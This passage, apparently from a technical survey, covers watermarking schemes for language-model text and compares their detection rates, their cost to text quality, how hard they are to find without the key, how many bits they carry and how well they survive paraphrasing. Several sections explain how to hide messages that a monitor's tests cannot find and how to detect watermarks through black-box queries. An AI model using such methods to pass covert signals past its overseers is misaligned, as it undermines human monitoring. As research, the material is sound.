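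In real text, though, predictability varies from token to token. In a program where nine tokens out of ten are certain and the tenth is an even choice, Aaronson's total needs about 3,900 tokens to reach the same threshold. A detector given the positions of the open choices could skip the other tokens and would need only about 490 tokens, 49 of them open choices. Lattimore proves that without this information, the required length grows with 1/b² for any test, where b is the share of tokens that are open choices.

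Lattimore suggests using a small language model to find the places where several words could plausibly come next, which is the same idea as the entropy weights of Lu and colleagues. This approach may help less with prose. When Fernandez and colleagues skipped low-entropy tokens in rephrased passages from Dickens, detection never improved by more than 20%.

In brief trials, Lattimore's test did better than Aaronson's on artificial examples such as the 98/2 choice, but slightly worse on real language. For now, it is more important as a theoretical result than as a replacement for Aaronson's test.

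Huang and colleagues also compared how many tokens are needed in practice, using a standard benchmark and Llama-2-7B-chat. The table gives averages at a false-positive rate of 2%. Lower temperatures make the model more predictable, and at temperature 0 it always writes the most probable token.

| Method | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 65 | 63 | 77 | 136 |
| Gumbel sampling | impossible | 890 | 190 | 93 |
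| Huang and colleagues' scheme | impossible | 60.5 | 24 | 15 |

At a temperature of 1, Gumbel sampling needs less text to be detected than the green list does. At 0.3 it needs 14 times as much, because a green list can push the model away from its preferred token and Gumbel sampling can't. The scheme in the last row needs so little text because its detector has the model and the prompt, which few detectors would have in practice.

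Chat models can be too predictable for reliable watermark detection, even at ordinary settings. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested their watermark on Alpaca-7B, an early open assistant whose responses had a median length of about 100 tokens. They detected only about a quarter of the responses at a false-positive rate of 1%.

### Which method gives the best trade-off?

Recent comparisons disagree about Gumbel sampling. Fernandez and colleagues at Meta tested watermarks on text that a model had rephrased. In the main experiment, Llama-3.2-3B rewrote 100 passages of about 200 tokens from Dickens's novels. A second model judged how natural each version was, given the original, and the key-holder's test measured the watermark's strength. With ordinary random sampling, Gumbel sampling had the best trade-off between naturalness and watermark strength, ahead of SynthID-Text and MorphMark, a green-list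 method that adjusts its boost to the probability of the green tokens.

Gumbel sampling's lead depends on how the program generates text. The other methods improved considerably with beam search, which keeps several partial versions of a text and continues the most probable ones. Beam search can't help Gumbel sampling, which allows only one continuation for each context. The rephrasing task also hides the scheme's main weakness, its lack of variety, because people rarely need many different rewrites of the same passage.

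Of the nine methods compared in the June 2026 study by Park and colleagues, Gumbel sampling changed perplexity the most and had the lowest AUROC, one of the study's two measures of detection. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen marked text scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The study used small models to continue Wikipedia articles and news stories in six languages, with 500 texts for each combination of language and source. The table shows results for six of the nine methods.

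| Method | AUROC | Marked texts caught at 5% false positives | Average change in median perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 0.9982 | 99.5% | 1.290 |
| Green list with entropy weights | 0.9990 | 99.7% | 1.115 |
| MorphMark | 0.9902 | 96.4% | 0.425 |
| Gumbel sampling | 0.9876 | 97.8% | 1.310 |
| SynthID-Text | 0.9972 | 99.3% | 0.463 |
| LUNA | 0.9959 | 98.7% | 0.045 |

Gumbel sampling changed perplexity more than a green list did, even though it preserves every word probability. Reused random numbers are the likely cause, because Gumbel sampling also had the largest effect on two measures of repeated wording. It changed one of them, the share of distinct words, almost 12 times as much as SynthID-Text did.

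Park and colleagues' own method, LUNA, is a SynthID-style tournament with 5, 15 or 30 layers, depending on how many kinds of word could plausibly come next. After "a quiet", for example, the next word is nearly always a noun, so the tournament has few layers. The detector works out the number of layers from the text with a grammatical tagger and a table of statistics, so it needs no language model.

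The 0.045 figure makes LUNA look better than it should because, for each language and source, Park and colleagues chose the setting that gave the smallest change in perplexity, the same measure they report. With one setting for all texts, the change was between 0.10 and 0.14, still well below the changes for the other methods. SynthID-Text ran with about 28 layers at nearly every token, far more than LUNA's average, so part of the difference between them may come from LUNA's use of fewer layers.

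Nearly all the detection scores are above 0.99, so they hardly distinguish the methods. A false-positive rate of 5% would also be far too high for a teacher or a platform. The quality differences are more informative, but they come from models with at most 3 billion parameters.

Fernandez and colleagues found clearer differences between the methods on code, where none did well on both correctness and detection. Gumbel sampling again had the best trade-off. With Llama-3.1-8B at a temperature of 1.4, 71% of the rewritten programs still worked, and the test detected the watermark in 29% of those at a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3 at the same temperature, 90% worked, but the test detected the watermark in almost none of them. The larger model put so much probability on a single next token that the watermark could hardly affect the choice. If this pattern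 continues, distortion-free watermarks will become harder to detect in code as models improve.

### Weaker layers in a tournament

Limited entropy also weakens the later layers of SynthID-Text's tournament, because each layer uses some of it up. In the tea and coffee example, the first layer moves the probabilities towards one drink or the other, which leaves less entropy for the next layer. The expected value falls from 0.594 in the first layer to 0.585 in the second, and it keeps falling. The detector's plain average gives the late layers as much weight as the early ones, although the late layers add little besides random variation.

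In February 2026, Chen and colleagues proposed making each layer weaker. After each layer, the program mixes the new and old probabilities, weighted 80% and 20%. The result is still distortion-free because both sets, averaged over all keys, equal the model's own probabilities. The early layers give less evidence but leave more entropy for the later ones.

Chen and colleagues tested this with 30 layers at a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000:

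| Model | Length in tokens | Caught at full strength | Caught at 80% strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 150 | 68.3% | 74.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 250 | 88.4% | 90.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 150 | 58.8% | 64.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 250 | 83.2% | 87.4% |

The best strength was around 80%. On Mistral at full strength, detection was better with 25 layers than with 30, catching 85.5% of the 250-token texts. A detector that gave the later layers less weight might recover some of the same gain without changing how the model writes.

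## Watermarks that cannot be found without the key

Gumbel sampling and SynthID-Text preserve the model's probabilities within a single answer, but because the provider reuses its key, patterns can appear across several answers. Cryptographers have designed watermarks that stay hidden even from someone who collects as many answers as time allows.

### From one answer to many

*Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (Wang and Shang, 2025) distinguishes distortion-free watermarks from undetectable ones. The guarantee of a distortion-free watermark covers only a single text, while an undetectable watermark prevents outsiders from telling the marked model from the original across many queries.

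*Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) defines the stronger guarantee through a game like that of Hopper and colleagues. A tester can query the original model and a second model, which is either another copy or the watermarked version, and can base each prompt on earlier answers. The watermark is undetectable if no efficient tester can do more than negligibly better than guessing which the second model is. Such a watermark also causes no loss of quality that a program could efficiently measure, because measuring the loss would reveal the watermark.

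The game is hard for the watermark's designer to win because the tester can choose any prompt. The tester can ask for the capital of France, where almost any departure from "Paris" would stand out, or send one prompt a thousand times. Christ and Gunn (2024), in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, show why hashing the last few tokens fails. If the random numbers depend on a window of ℓ random bits, windows start to repeat after about 2^(ℓ/2) samples, or roughly 1,000 for 20 bits. A longer window delays this but makes the watermark less robust. The shared list of random numbers that Kuditipudi and colleagues use also repeats, because the detector can search only a list of limited length.

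### Seeding the watermark with the answer's own opening

Each answer needs fresh random numbers, and the detector must be able to reconstruct them. A random label on each answer would allow this, but a visible label would give the watermark away. Christ and colleagues use the opening of the answer as the label:

1. The program turns each token into a series of binary choices, about 17 for GPT-4's vocabulary of 100,277 tokens, and writes one bit at a time.
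2. It samples the first bits in the ordinary way and adds up −log₂ p for each, where p is the probability the model gave that bit.
3. When the total reaches λ, the security parameter, the text so far becomes the seed.
4. For every later bit, a pseudorandom function combines the key, the seed and the bit's position into a number u between 0 and 1. The program writes a 1 if u is no larger than the model's probability of a 1, and a 0 otherwise.

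Any particular seed has a probability of at most 2^−λ, so two answers almost never share one. At λ = 128, the chance of a repeat among a billion answers is less than 1 in 10²⁰. As long as the seeds differ, the numbers look freshly random to anyone without the key. The answer "Paris" carries no watermark because it ends before the program starts marking. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which is a standard assumption in cryptography. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

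Detection doesn't require the model or the prompt. The text doesn't mark where the seed ends, so the detector tries every possible opening of the text as the seed. For each one, it adds up a score over the later bits, ln(1/u) for a 1 and ln(1/(1 − u)) for a 0.

### Why the required entropy grows with the square root of the length

Each bit of unmarked text scores 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, so the total over L bits varies by about √L through chance alone. In marked text, the total rises by the surprisal of the marked bits, in nats. That rise has to stand out from the chance variation, so the entropy required is proportional to √L and doubles when the text is four times as long.

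Christ and colleagues set the threshold λ standard deviations above the average. They allow the same margin again for marked texts that score low by chance, and add the entropy used up by the seed. They prove that the detector almost never misses a text whose entropy, in bits, is at least

(4 / ln 2) × λ × √L

A common choice for λ in cryptography is 128. If a text has T tokens of 17 bits each and H bits of entropy per token, the condition becomes

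T ≥ 566 × λ² / H²

At 1 bit of entropy per token, that is 9.3 million tokens, the length of dozens of novels. No chatbot answer comes close.

Most of this length comes from using λ for two purposes. The secrecy depends on the entropy of the seed and not on the detector's threshold, and a threshold of 128 standard deviations is far stricter than anyone needs. Suppose the seed keeps its 128 bits, but the detector flags texts at six standard deviations and ignores seeds that end within the last few tokens. The false-positive rate is then around 1 in 10,000, and half of marked texts pass at these lengths:

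| Entropy per token | Tokens required by the proof | Tokens with the lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 bits (about that of Llama 3 on chatbot instructions) | 21 million | 3,000 |
| 1 bit | 9.3 million | 1,400 |
| 3.57 bits (about that of Llama-2-7b on web text) | 730,000 | 140 |

With the lower threshold, the error is no longer guaranteed to be negligible, but the watermark is just as hard to find without the key. Even so, most chatbot answers are shorter than 1,400 tokens.

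Christ and colleagues also describe a simpler scheme whose entropy requirement does not grow with the square root of the answer's length. It needs only 6λ bits at any length, or 768 bits at λ = 128. The program generates whole answers until a keyed function of one of them gives b zeros in a row. A false-positive rate of 1 in 1,024 takes about 1,025 generations per answer, which is far too slow for a chatbot. Christ and colleagues leave open whether an efficient scheme can avoid the square-root growth.

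A second version of the main scheme works on excerpts by starting a new seed whenever enough entropy has accumulated. Its bound is twice as high, so the proof requires four times as much text. The detector also has to try every combination of a seed's start, its end and the end of the marked passage, which is about 2 trillion for 1,400 tokens.

### Codes that look random

An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that the receiver can recover it after some of the symbols change. This redundancy usually leaves a visible pattern, as when a code repeats every bit three times. Christ and Gunn's pseudorandom codes have a pattern that only the key-holder can detect.

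The key is a list of secret parity checks. Each check covers a few positions in the codeword and passes if an even number of them hold a 1. To make a codeword, the program picks a random string that passes every check and then flips a fraction of its bits at random.

The watermark replaces the sampler's random bits with a new codeword for each answer. The text copies the codeword where the model gives 0 and 1 equal probability, but agrees with it only 60% of the time where the model gives one of them 90% probability. The detector treats the text as a damaged codeword and counts how many of the code's checks hold. In unmarked text, about half of them do.

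Suppose each check covers ten positions. If 10% of the bits are wrong, 55.4% of the checks hold, and about 1,400 checks are enough for an average z of 4. If 25% are wrong, only 50.05% hold, and the detector needs about 17 million checks to reach the same z. The text must have at least about as many bits as there are checks, so the method quickly becomes impractical as the writing gets more predictable.

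Checks on fewer positions are easier for the key-holder to use, but also easier for an outsider to guess. A codeword of 10,000 bits has about 170 billion possible checks on three positions, which a computer could try one by one, but about 3 × 10³³ on ten positions. Christ and Gunn therefore let the number of positions in each check grow with the logarithm of the codeword's length.

All codewords share the same hidden structure, so the detector doesn't have to search through seeds, however many answers the model has given. Detection doesn't require the opening of the answer to survive intact, and the code can correct a share of later edits. *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* reports that pseudorandom codes also produced the first provably undetectable watermark for image models.

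This requires a stronger assumption than the existence of one-way functions. In the problem of learning parity with noise, an attacker sees records of whether many sums of secret bits are odd or even, but some of the records are wrong. He could find the secret by ordinary algebra if there were no errors. The assumption is that the errors prevent him from even telling the records from coin flips.

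Christ and Gunn's proof works under either of two assumptions. The first is that this problem is hard even for attackers whose computing time grows as fast as 2^O(√n), where n is the problem size. The second is that this problem is hard only for polynomial-time attackers, but that planted XOR is hard for them too. In planted XOR, the attacker must detect a parity check hidden in otherwise random data.

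Christ and Gunn have already had to revise the second condition, because an anonymous reviewer pointed out a published result that made planted XOR easy to solve at the settings they first chose. They changed the settings. The problem did not affect the proof based only on learning parity with noise. *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (2026) still cites the stronger form of the learning parity with noise assumption as the basis for pseudorandom codes.

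### Finding ordinary watermarks through queries alone

*Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) tests how well the more common schemes stay hidden from someone who sees only the text of the answers, with no access to token probabilities and no control over the temperature.

To test for a green-list watermark, the tester asks the model to complete a sentence such as "I bought" with a random word from a list of four fruits, placing a repeated digit just before the gap. A green list depends only on the last few tokens, so the digit can affect which fruits the watermark favours, but the earlier verb cannot. The tester therefore looks for fruit preferences that change with the digit in the same way for every verb. Gloaguen and colleagues used ten sentence openings and nine digits, with 100 answers for each pair, for a total of 9,000 queries.

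To detect a watermark that uses a shared list of random numbers, the tester sends the prompt "This is the story of" 1,000 times and counts the different 50-token continuations. An ordinary model almost never repeats a continuation of this length. If the list has 256 starting places, the tester should expect about 251 different continuations, and with 2,048, about 791.

The third family of watermarks leaves a token unmarked if its context is already in a stored history. The tester asks the model to copy a random string and then choose between two fruits. Repeating the query shows the model's unmarked preference, because the string is now in the history. The tester then repeats the query with the history cleared each time, by waiting or by switching accounts, and compares the two sets of choices.

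| Watermark family | Cases detected | Queries | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green lists | 54 of 56 | 8,100 | $2.43 |
| Shared list of random numbers | 14 of 14 | 1,000 | $0.28 |
| Stored history of contexts | 21 of 21 | 150 | $0.10 |

Each case pairs one of seven open models with one watermark setting. A case counts as detected if the median p-value over repeated runs was below 0.05. The p-value is the chance of a result at least this strong if the model had no watermark. Costs use GPT-4o prices from November 2024, and the green-list estimate assumes slightly fewer queries than the experiment used. Single runs were less reliable than the medians. On Llama-2-13B, for example, the third test detected one watermark in only 56% of runs and another in only 62%. No test gave a median p-value below 0.05 on a model without a watermark.

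The green-list test also detected SynthID-Text on Gemma 7B, with a median p-value over 100 runs that rounded to zero. The watermark's keyed preferences recur when the same few tokens come before a choice, so the tester had to match the number of repeated digits to the number of those tokens.

Turning the watermark off for every second query left most of the schemes detectable. But leaving a random 5% of tokens unwatermarked hid the 2,048-place list from the 1,000-query test, because few 50-token answers then repeated exactly.

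Gloaguen and colleagues also tried a version of Gumbel sampling, borrowing from Christ and colleagues, that marks a token only if the few tokens before it were surprising enough. Raising that threshold weakened both the key-holder's test and the keyless test, but the keyless test weakened faster.

In 2025, Wang and Shang gave a theoretical explanation for these failures, showing that the random numbers in many existing watermarks follow patterns simple enough for an efficient program to learn from samples. Their practical alternative moves through a shared list by a random step of up to d places after each token, whereas Kuditipudi and colleagues' scheme always moves by one. With 256 places, d = 2 and 50 tokens, the number of possible paths rises from 256 to about 3 × 10¹⁷, so counting repeated answers would no longer work. This version has no proof of undetectability, but they also give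 a theoretical construction that is provably undetectable under a variant of the parity assumption.

### What a clean test tells a monitor

Suppose a monitor believes that one text in 1,000 carries a hidden signal, and his test finds none in a particular text. If the signals come from a green list that the test nearly always catches, he can be much more confident that the text is clean. With an undetectable scheme, marked and unmarked texts pass the test equally often, so the chance that this text carries a signal is still 1 in 1,000. The same reasoning applies to secret communication, because Zamir (2024), in *Excuse me, sir?*, extended the scheme of Christ and colleagues to hide an arbitrary message.

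Gloaguen and colleagues tested GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.0 Pro through their APIs for three families of watermark and found none. This is evidence that the models did not use those families, but an undetectable watermark could still be present.

Christ and colleagues prove that a monitor with enough computing power to try every key could detect any watermark with a modest number of queries, but no real monitor has that much computing power.

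Practical limits are more useful to a monitor. In 2024, Gloaguen and colleagues wrote that the scheme of Christ and colleagues lacked experimental validation and that slow generation might make it hard to use. At the end of 2025, Wang and Shang still considered no provably undetectable scheme practical. Short answers often have too little entropy to provide a seed, let alone to carry a readable signal after it.

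A monitor has a firmer guarantee of finding a watermark when the text is predictable. Christ and colleagues show that a tester can expose a watermark in answers with at most t bits of entropy, using a number of queries that grows exponentially with t. This is feasible at 10 bits but not at 128. The tester compares how often each answer appears in the suspect model and in a trusted copy, so the method doesn't work for someone who can only read the suspect model's output.

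These limits are less relevant to two parties who share a model and a prompt. The detector needs long texts because it works without either. Alice and Bob have both, so with list decoding they need only about 190 tokens of Llama 3's output for a 128-bit message.

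## Watermarks that carry a message

A provider may want to know whether its model wrote a text and, if so, which user requested it. It can give each user a separate key, or use one key for everyone and encode the user's number in the watermark. Identifying one of N users takes log₂ N bits, so 8 bits are enough for 256 users and 28 bits for about 268 million. The same bits could instead record a date or a model version. Including these alongside the user's number would leave fewer bits for that number, because the watermark's capacity is limited.

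### Detecting a mark and naming a user

*Watermark Forensics for Generative Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares detection with attribution on GPT-2, using a green-list watermark with γ = 0.25 and δ = 2. On average, 62% of the tokens were green under the right user's key and 25% under anyone else's.

Detection was almost certain at about 28 tokens, regardless of the number of users. Identifying the right user half the time took 16 tokens with 256 users and 61 with 268 million, an increase of about 2.3 tokens each time the number of users doubled. The figure for 256 users is below 28 only because being right half the time is a lower standard than near-certain detection.

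The sample-size rule explains this growth. Suppose the reader computes a likelihood ratio for each user, comparing how probable the text's colours are with that user's key and without it. An innocent user's ratio has at most a 1 in N chance of reaching N. With N users to tell apart, the true user's ratio therefore has to reach about N to stand out, which takes

n ≈ ln N / d

tokens, where d is the divergence per token. At a green share of 62%, d is 0.305 nats. Doubling N adds ln 2, or 0.693 nats, and 0.693 / 0.305 is 2.3 tokens, the same increase that Li and colleagues measured.

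A provider that accuses people of misuse needs to be right far more than half the time. To keep the chance of naming any innocent user below 1 in 1,000, the ratio has to reach 1,000 times the number of users. For 268 million users, that takes about 86 tokens, or about 1,070 with a more predictable model and a green share of 35%.

A better decoder cannot remove the dependence on N. Li and colleagues use a standard result from information theory, Fano's inequality, to set a minimum error rate:

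error ≥ 1 − (n × d + ln 2) / ln N

With 28 tokens of text and 268 million possible users, a detector that counts green tokens must fail to identify the right user at least 52% of the time, even though the text is almost certainly watermarked.

The constant figure of 28 tokens applies when the reader tests one known key. If every user has a separate key and the reader must try them all to learn whether a text is marked, each test needs a stricter threshold, and detection also takes longer as N grows.

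### Finding messages in unmarked text

A decoder that picks the best match among all possible messages will find one in any text, including text a person wrote. In *Block-wise Codeword Embedding for Reliable Multi-bit Text Watermarking*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reproduced an earlier method based on error correction and found that it flagged more than 90% of unmarked texts as watermarked. The error correction had turned random patterns into valid messages.

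Their own method, BREW, divides the text into blocks, puts a complete copy of the message in each, and uses the key to disguise each copy differently. The decoder first chooses a message by a vote across the blocks. It then works out what each block should contain if that message is correct, and accepts the message only if enough blocks match. On 200-token texts with 10% of the words replaced by synonyms, BREW detected 96.5% of marked texts and flagged 2% of unmarked ones. That is a large improvement, but a 2% false-alarm rate is still far too high for accusing individual users.

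### What a reader can do with the model

A watermark reader who has the model and the prompt, as Bob does in steganography, can name users from very short texts.

Li and colleagues analyse this case for watermarks that preserve the model's probabilities, such as Gumbel sampling. With a given prompt, each user's key produces exactly one text, so the reader can regenerate the text with every key and look for a match. A wrong key matches by accident with probability p, the probability that the model gives the text. The reader names a user only if p is below δ/N, which keeps the chance of naming any innocent user below δ. This takes about

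(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / h

tokens, where h is the entropy per token in nats. They measured 3.81 nats per token on marked GPT-2 text. For 268 million users and δ = 1 in 1,000, that comes to about 7 tokens, compared with 86 for the green list.

A more obvious approach is to wait until the expected number of accidental matches falls below one. Li and colleagues show that on GPT-2, Pythia-410M and Qwen2.5-0.5B, this takes about 1.6 times as much text as checking the probability of the actual text, because a few very predictable texts cause most of the accidental matches.

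However, the method requires an exact match, so changing a single word defeats it. The reader also needs the original prompt.

### Why not knowing the model costs capacity

Suppose a model knows only three words, coffee, milk and tea, and at each step it considers two of them equally likely. The writer uses a key shared with the reader to encrypt the message into bits that look random. To send a 0, the writer picks the word that comes first alphabetically, and to send a 1, the other. Since 0 and 1 are equally likely, each of the two words keeps its 50% probability.

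A reader with the model sees which two words were possible and always recovers the bit. A reader without the model has only the word itself:

| Word | What the reader without the model learns |
|---|---|
| coffee | The bit is 0, because coffee always comes first |
| milk | Nothing, because milk comes after coffee but before tea |
| tea | The bit is 1, because tea always comes last |

Each word appears a third of the time, so this reader learns 2/3 of a bit per word on average, although the entropy is 1 bit. A larger vocabulary has more words like milk, which could have been either the first or the second of their pair. *ARCMARK* (Gilani, Vithana and colleagues, 2026) proves that the most this reader can learn falls towards 0.2787 bits per token as the vocabulary grows. At that limit, the reader loses 72% of the capacity by not knowing which pair each word came from.

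Their general formula for the capacity is

C = max I(W; X), subject to Pr(X = x | Q = q) = q(x)

Here Q is the model's next-token distribution, X is the token, and W combines the message with the random numbers that the writer and reader share. I(W; X) is the information that the token gives about W. The maximum is over all ways of generating W and all rules for choosing a token from W and Q. The condition requires that, averaged over W, each token is chosen with the probability the model gives it. If the reader also knew Q, the same calculation would give the average entropy of the model's distributions, which is the steganographic limit.

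The formula assumes that each distribution is drawn independently at random, that the writer sees it only when its turn comes, and that the reader never sees it. In real text, a reader could use another model to guess the alternatives from the earlier words, which might recover part of the loss. Gilani and colleagues have not calculated the capacity for realistic text.

### ArcMark's measured rates

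ArcMark, the scheme that Gilani and colleagues built from this analysis, places every token on a circle in an order that depends on the key. The message and the key together set a target point on the circle for each token of the text. ArcMark favours tokens near the target as much as it can without changing the model's probabilities when averaged over the keys. To read the message, the decoder adds up the distances between the text's tokens and the targets for each possible message, then picks the message with the smallest total.

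Each target depends on the whole message, so every token provides evidence about all the bits. BiMark, an earlier distortion-free scheme, instead puts one bit in each token and decodes each bit by a vote. One wrong bit makes a user's number wrong, so if each of 16 bits is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, the full number is right only 85% of the time.

Gilani and colleagues hid 16-bit messages in continuations of news articles, sampling at temperature 1 from the 50 most likely tokens. The table shows how often the decoder got the message wrong in 1,000 trials.

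| Tokens | Bits per token | ArcMark, Llama3-8B | BiMark, Llama3-8B | ArcMark, Qwen3-8B | BiMark, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.32 | 40.2% | 84.7% | 53.4% | 91.0% |
| 100 | 0.16 | 9.7% | 47.0% | 19.5% | 60.5% |
| 200 | 0.08 | 3.0% | 14.4% | 8.4% | 26.3% |
| 300 | 0.05 | 2.4% | 5.8% | 6.3% | 16.9% |

ArcMark needs roughly half as much text as BiMark to reach the same error rate. But its error rate falls slowly after 200 tokens, probably because some texts are too predictable or repetitive to hold a message. An error rate of 2.4% would still be high for identifying users.

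These rates are also far below what steganography could achieve in the same text. The unmarked 100-token Llama texts had an average perplexity of 5.77, which corresponds to about 2.5 bits per token. ArcMark's 0.16 bits per token is about 6% of that. The reader's lack of knowledge explains only part of the gap, because a short message also needs redundancy to be readable in a short text.

ArcMark's effect on quality seems small. On HumanEval programming problems, the share solved within five attempts fell from 74.8% to 70.0% on Llama and rose from 78.5% to 79.7% on Qwen. With 164 problems, either change could be due to chance. Perplexity on 300-token Llama texts fell from 5.37 to 5.16, although a distortion-free scheme should leave it unchanged. Repeated phrases may be the cause. ArcMark generates its random numbers from the key and the last three tokens, so its text can repeat phrases, as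 it can with Gumbel sampling.

Trying every message also limits the payload. Two bytes give 65,536 candidates, but four bytes give 4.3 billion.

### Looking ahead in diffusion models

A writer who can see several upcoming choices before committing to any of them can recover some of the lost capacity. Diffusion language models make this possible, because they work on a whole block of text at once. Guo, Kann and colleagues (2026), in *Covert Multi-bit LLM Watermarking*, calculated the capacity for this case as

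C = max I(U; X) − I(U; S)

where S is the set of distributions the writer sees in advance and U is the signal the writer chooses after seeing them. The second term is the cost of fitting the signal to choices that the reader cannot see.

In the earlier example, two tokens from a large vocabulary are equally likely. The writer and reader divide the vocabulary into two halves, labelled 0 and 1. About half the time, the two tokens have different labels, so the writer can choose either label. Otherwise, both have the same label, so the writer has no choice. The reader can't tell at which positions the writer had a choice.

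Suppose one of two positions is free and the other is fixed at 1. The writer can send one bit by making the sum of the two labels even for a 0 and odd for a 1. The reader recovers the bit by adding the labels, without knowing which position was free. A writer who sees only one token at a time could not do this reliably, because if the free position came first, the writer would have to choose its label before knowing the second label. Longer codes based on the same idea approach 0.5 bits per token.

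| Who sees the model's probabilities | Bits per token | Tokens for a 28-bit user number |
|---|---|---|
| Writer and reader | 1 | 28 |
| Writer only, a whole block in advance | 0.5 | 56 |
| Writer only, one token at a time | 0.28 | 100 |

Guo and colleagues tested a practical version on LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model, and embedded 0.375 bits per token in text with an average entropy of 0.5 bits. Fewer than 10% of the bits were wrong. Each text consisted of two blocks of eight tokens, so each message had only six bits. If each bit had a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, all six would be right about half the time.

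The scheme takes much more computation as blocks get longer. Its reader also needs the probabilities that the writer's program learned for each block, which is more information than ArcMark's reader has but less than Bob has, since Bob has the model itself. The key has to supply random bits to disguise the message, and in the main test the key was as long as the message.

### Exact on average, or exact for every key

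ArcMark preserves the model's probabilities on average over the keys. *SIMPLEMARK* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a scheme that preserved them exactly for every key could not carry a message.

A single token is enough to show why. Suppose the model gives tea and coffee 50% each, and the writer and reader share one random key bit. The writer chooses the word from this table:

| Key bit | Message 0 | Message 1 |
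|---|---|---|
| 0 | tea | coffee |
| 1 | coffee | tea |

For any message, one value of the key bit produces "tea" and the other produces "coffee", so each word has a probability of 50% when averaged over the key bit. A reader who knows the key bit recovers one full bit of the message. But once the key bit and message are fixed, one word has a probability of 100% instead of 50%.

If tea must keep its 50% probability for each value of the key bit separately, the reader learns nothing about the message from the word. With key bit 0, for example, the writer must choose tea half the time whether the message is 0 or 1. The same argument works for any number of tokens and messages.

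SimpleMark therefore allows a small, fixed departure from the model's probabilities for every key. In the tea and coffee example, a shift of ε in either direction carries about 2.9ε² bits per token when ε is small. A shift from 50/50 to 60/40 carries 0.029 bits, and a shift to 70/30 carries 0.119 bits.

The stricter standard matters when the provider reuses its key, because repeating a prompt can expose the mark, as with Gumbel sampling. If the message also stays the same, about ten repeats are enough to expose the scheme in the table above, compared with about 1,400 for a shift of 0.05.

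To measure this effect, Kim and colleagues generated the next token 10,000 times for each of ten prompts. The total variation distance from the unmarked model was 46% to 57% for ArcMark and 51% to 65% for BiMark. SimpleMark's distance stayed within its chosen limit, apart from sampling noise.

SimpleMark's limit applies to each token, so evidence of the mark still accumulates as the text gets longer. At a limit of 0.05 nats per token, someone who had worked out which tokens the key favours could detect the mark in about 140 tokens, with a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000. Unlike ArcMark's decoder, SimpleMark's main decoder has to rerun the model on the original prompt. Kim and colleagues also offer a simpler decoder that doesn't need the model.

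The quality test used 198 graduate-level science questions, with Qwen3.5-9B and an 8-bit message. The model answered 110 correctly without a watermark, 109 with ArcMark, 102 or 103 with SimpleMark, depending on the version, and 94 with BiMark. The model tried each question only once, so only BiMark's drop is large enough to suggest a real loss. To avoid absurd words, SimpleMark could raise a token's probability at most 1,500-fold in these tests. That cap weakened the watermark on about 91% of tokens.

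### Limits set by the shared random numbers

The writer and reader's shared random numbers can come from an ordinary generator, or the provider can design their distribution around the model's probabilities. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Statistical Watermarking for LLMs*, worked out how much this design can help with detection alone. They require the false-positive rate to stay below α for any unmarked text, whoever wrote it. If the watermark preserves the model's distribution, the share of marked texts that the detector misses is then at least

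Σ max(Q(x) − α, 0)

where the sum is over all possible texts x and Q(x) is the probability the model gives each one. The reason is that a person could write the same text as the model. The detector may therefore flag a given text for at most a share α of the possible random numbers. If the model answers "Paris" half the time and α is 1 in 1,000, the detector misses at least 49.9% of marked answers. Allowing the watermark to shift the distribution by a total variation distance of 0.1 could reduce this to 39.9%.

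Designing the random numbers simplifies the detector but does not lower this limit, because suitable fixed ones can reach it too. The best detector for fixed random numbers needs the model's probabilities, while a fixed rule that doesn't use the model is enough for designed ones. These results concern whole texts, and no program could list every text a model might write, so practical versions have to work token by token.

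Huang, Tian and Narayanan (2026), in *Optimal Multi-bit Generative Watermarking Schemes Under Worst-Case False-Alarm Constraints*, settled the corresponding question for messages. With T possible messages, the lowest achievable miss rate is

1 − Σ min(α/T, Q(x))

The T messages must share the false-positive allowance α, so each gets only α/T. The researchers also showed that an earlier scheme thought to reach this limit does not, and gave two that do.

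The formula reproduces the growth with log N. Suppose each token is an even choice between two options, so any given text of n tokens has a probability of 1 in 2ⁿ. The miss rate can reach zero once that probability is no higher than α/T. At α = 1 in 1,000, this takes 10 tokens for a single message and 38 for 268 million messages, so a 28-bit user number requires 28 more tokens, one for each bit.

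Under ArcMark's limit, the same 28 bits take about 100 tokens for similar two-way choices from a large vocabulary. The difference arises because ArcMark generates its random numbers without using the model's probabilities. Designed random numbers already reflect those probabilities, so they give the reader some of the information that would otherwise require the model. But someone has to use the model to generate them for each prompt and get them to the reader.

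## Hidden signals after paraphrasing

Paraphrasing a text may damage a signal hidden in its choice of words, even when the meaning stays the same. For example, a model might write "The committee rejected the proposal because the costs were too high", and someone might reword it as "The committee turned down the proposal because it cost too much".

If Alice used range coding, Bob can correctly decode only the bits in "The committee". The paraphrase changed the next word from "rejected" to "turned", so he keeps the wrong part of the interval and the bits he decodes after that are noise. If each word is one token and carries 2 bits, he recovers about 4 of the 22 bits.

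A green-list watermark loses less of its signal. If each word's colour depends only on the word before it, the signal survives wherever two neighbouring words stay together. Three of the original sentence's ten pairs reappear: "The committee", "the proposal" and "proposal because". The new pairs are green only by chance. If the colour depended on the two preceding words, only "the proposal because" would survive, and if it depended on four, nothing would.

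### How much more text the detector needs

If a share r of the evidence survives, the excess of green tokens shrinks from g − γ to r(g − γ). The length needed for an average z of 4 becomes

T = 16γ(1−γ) / (r²(g − γ)²)

so it rises by a factor of 1/r². For γ = 0.25 and an original green share of 50%:

| Share of evidence left (r) | Increase in length | Tokens for an average z of 4 | Tokens to catch 95% of marked texts |
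|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 48 | 105 |
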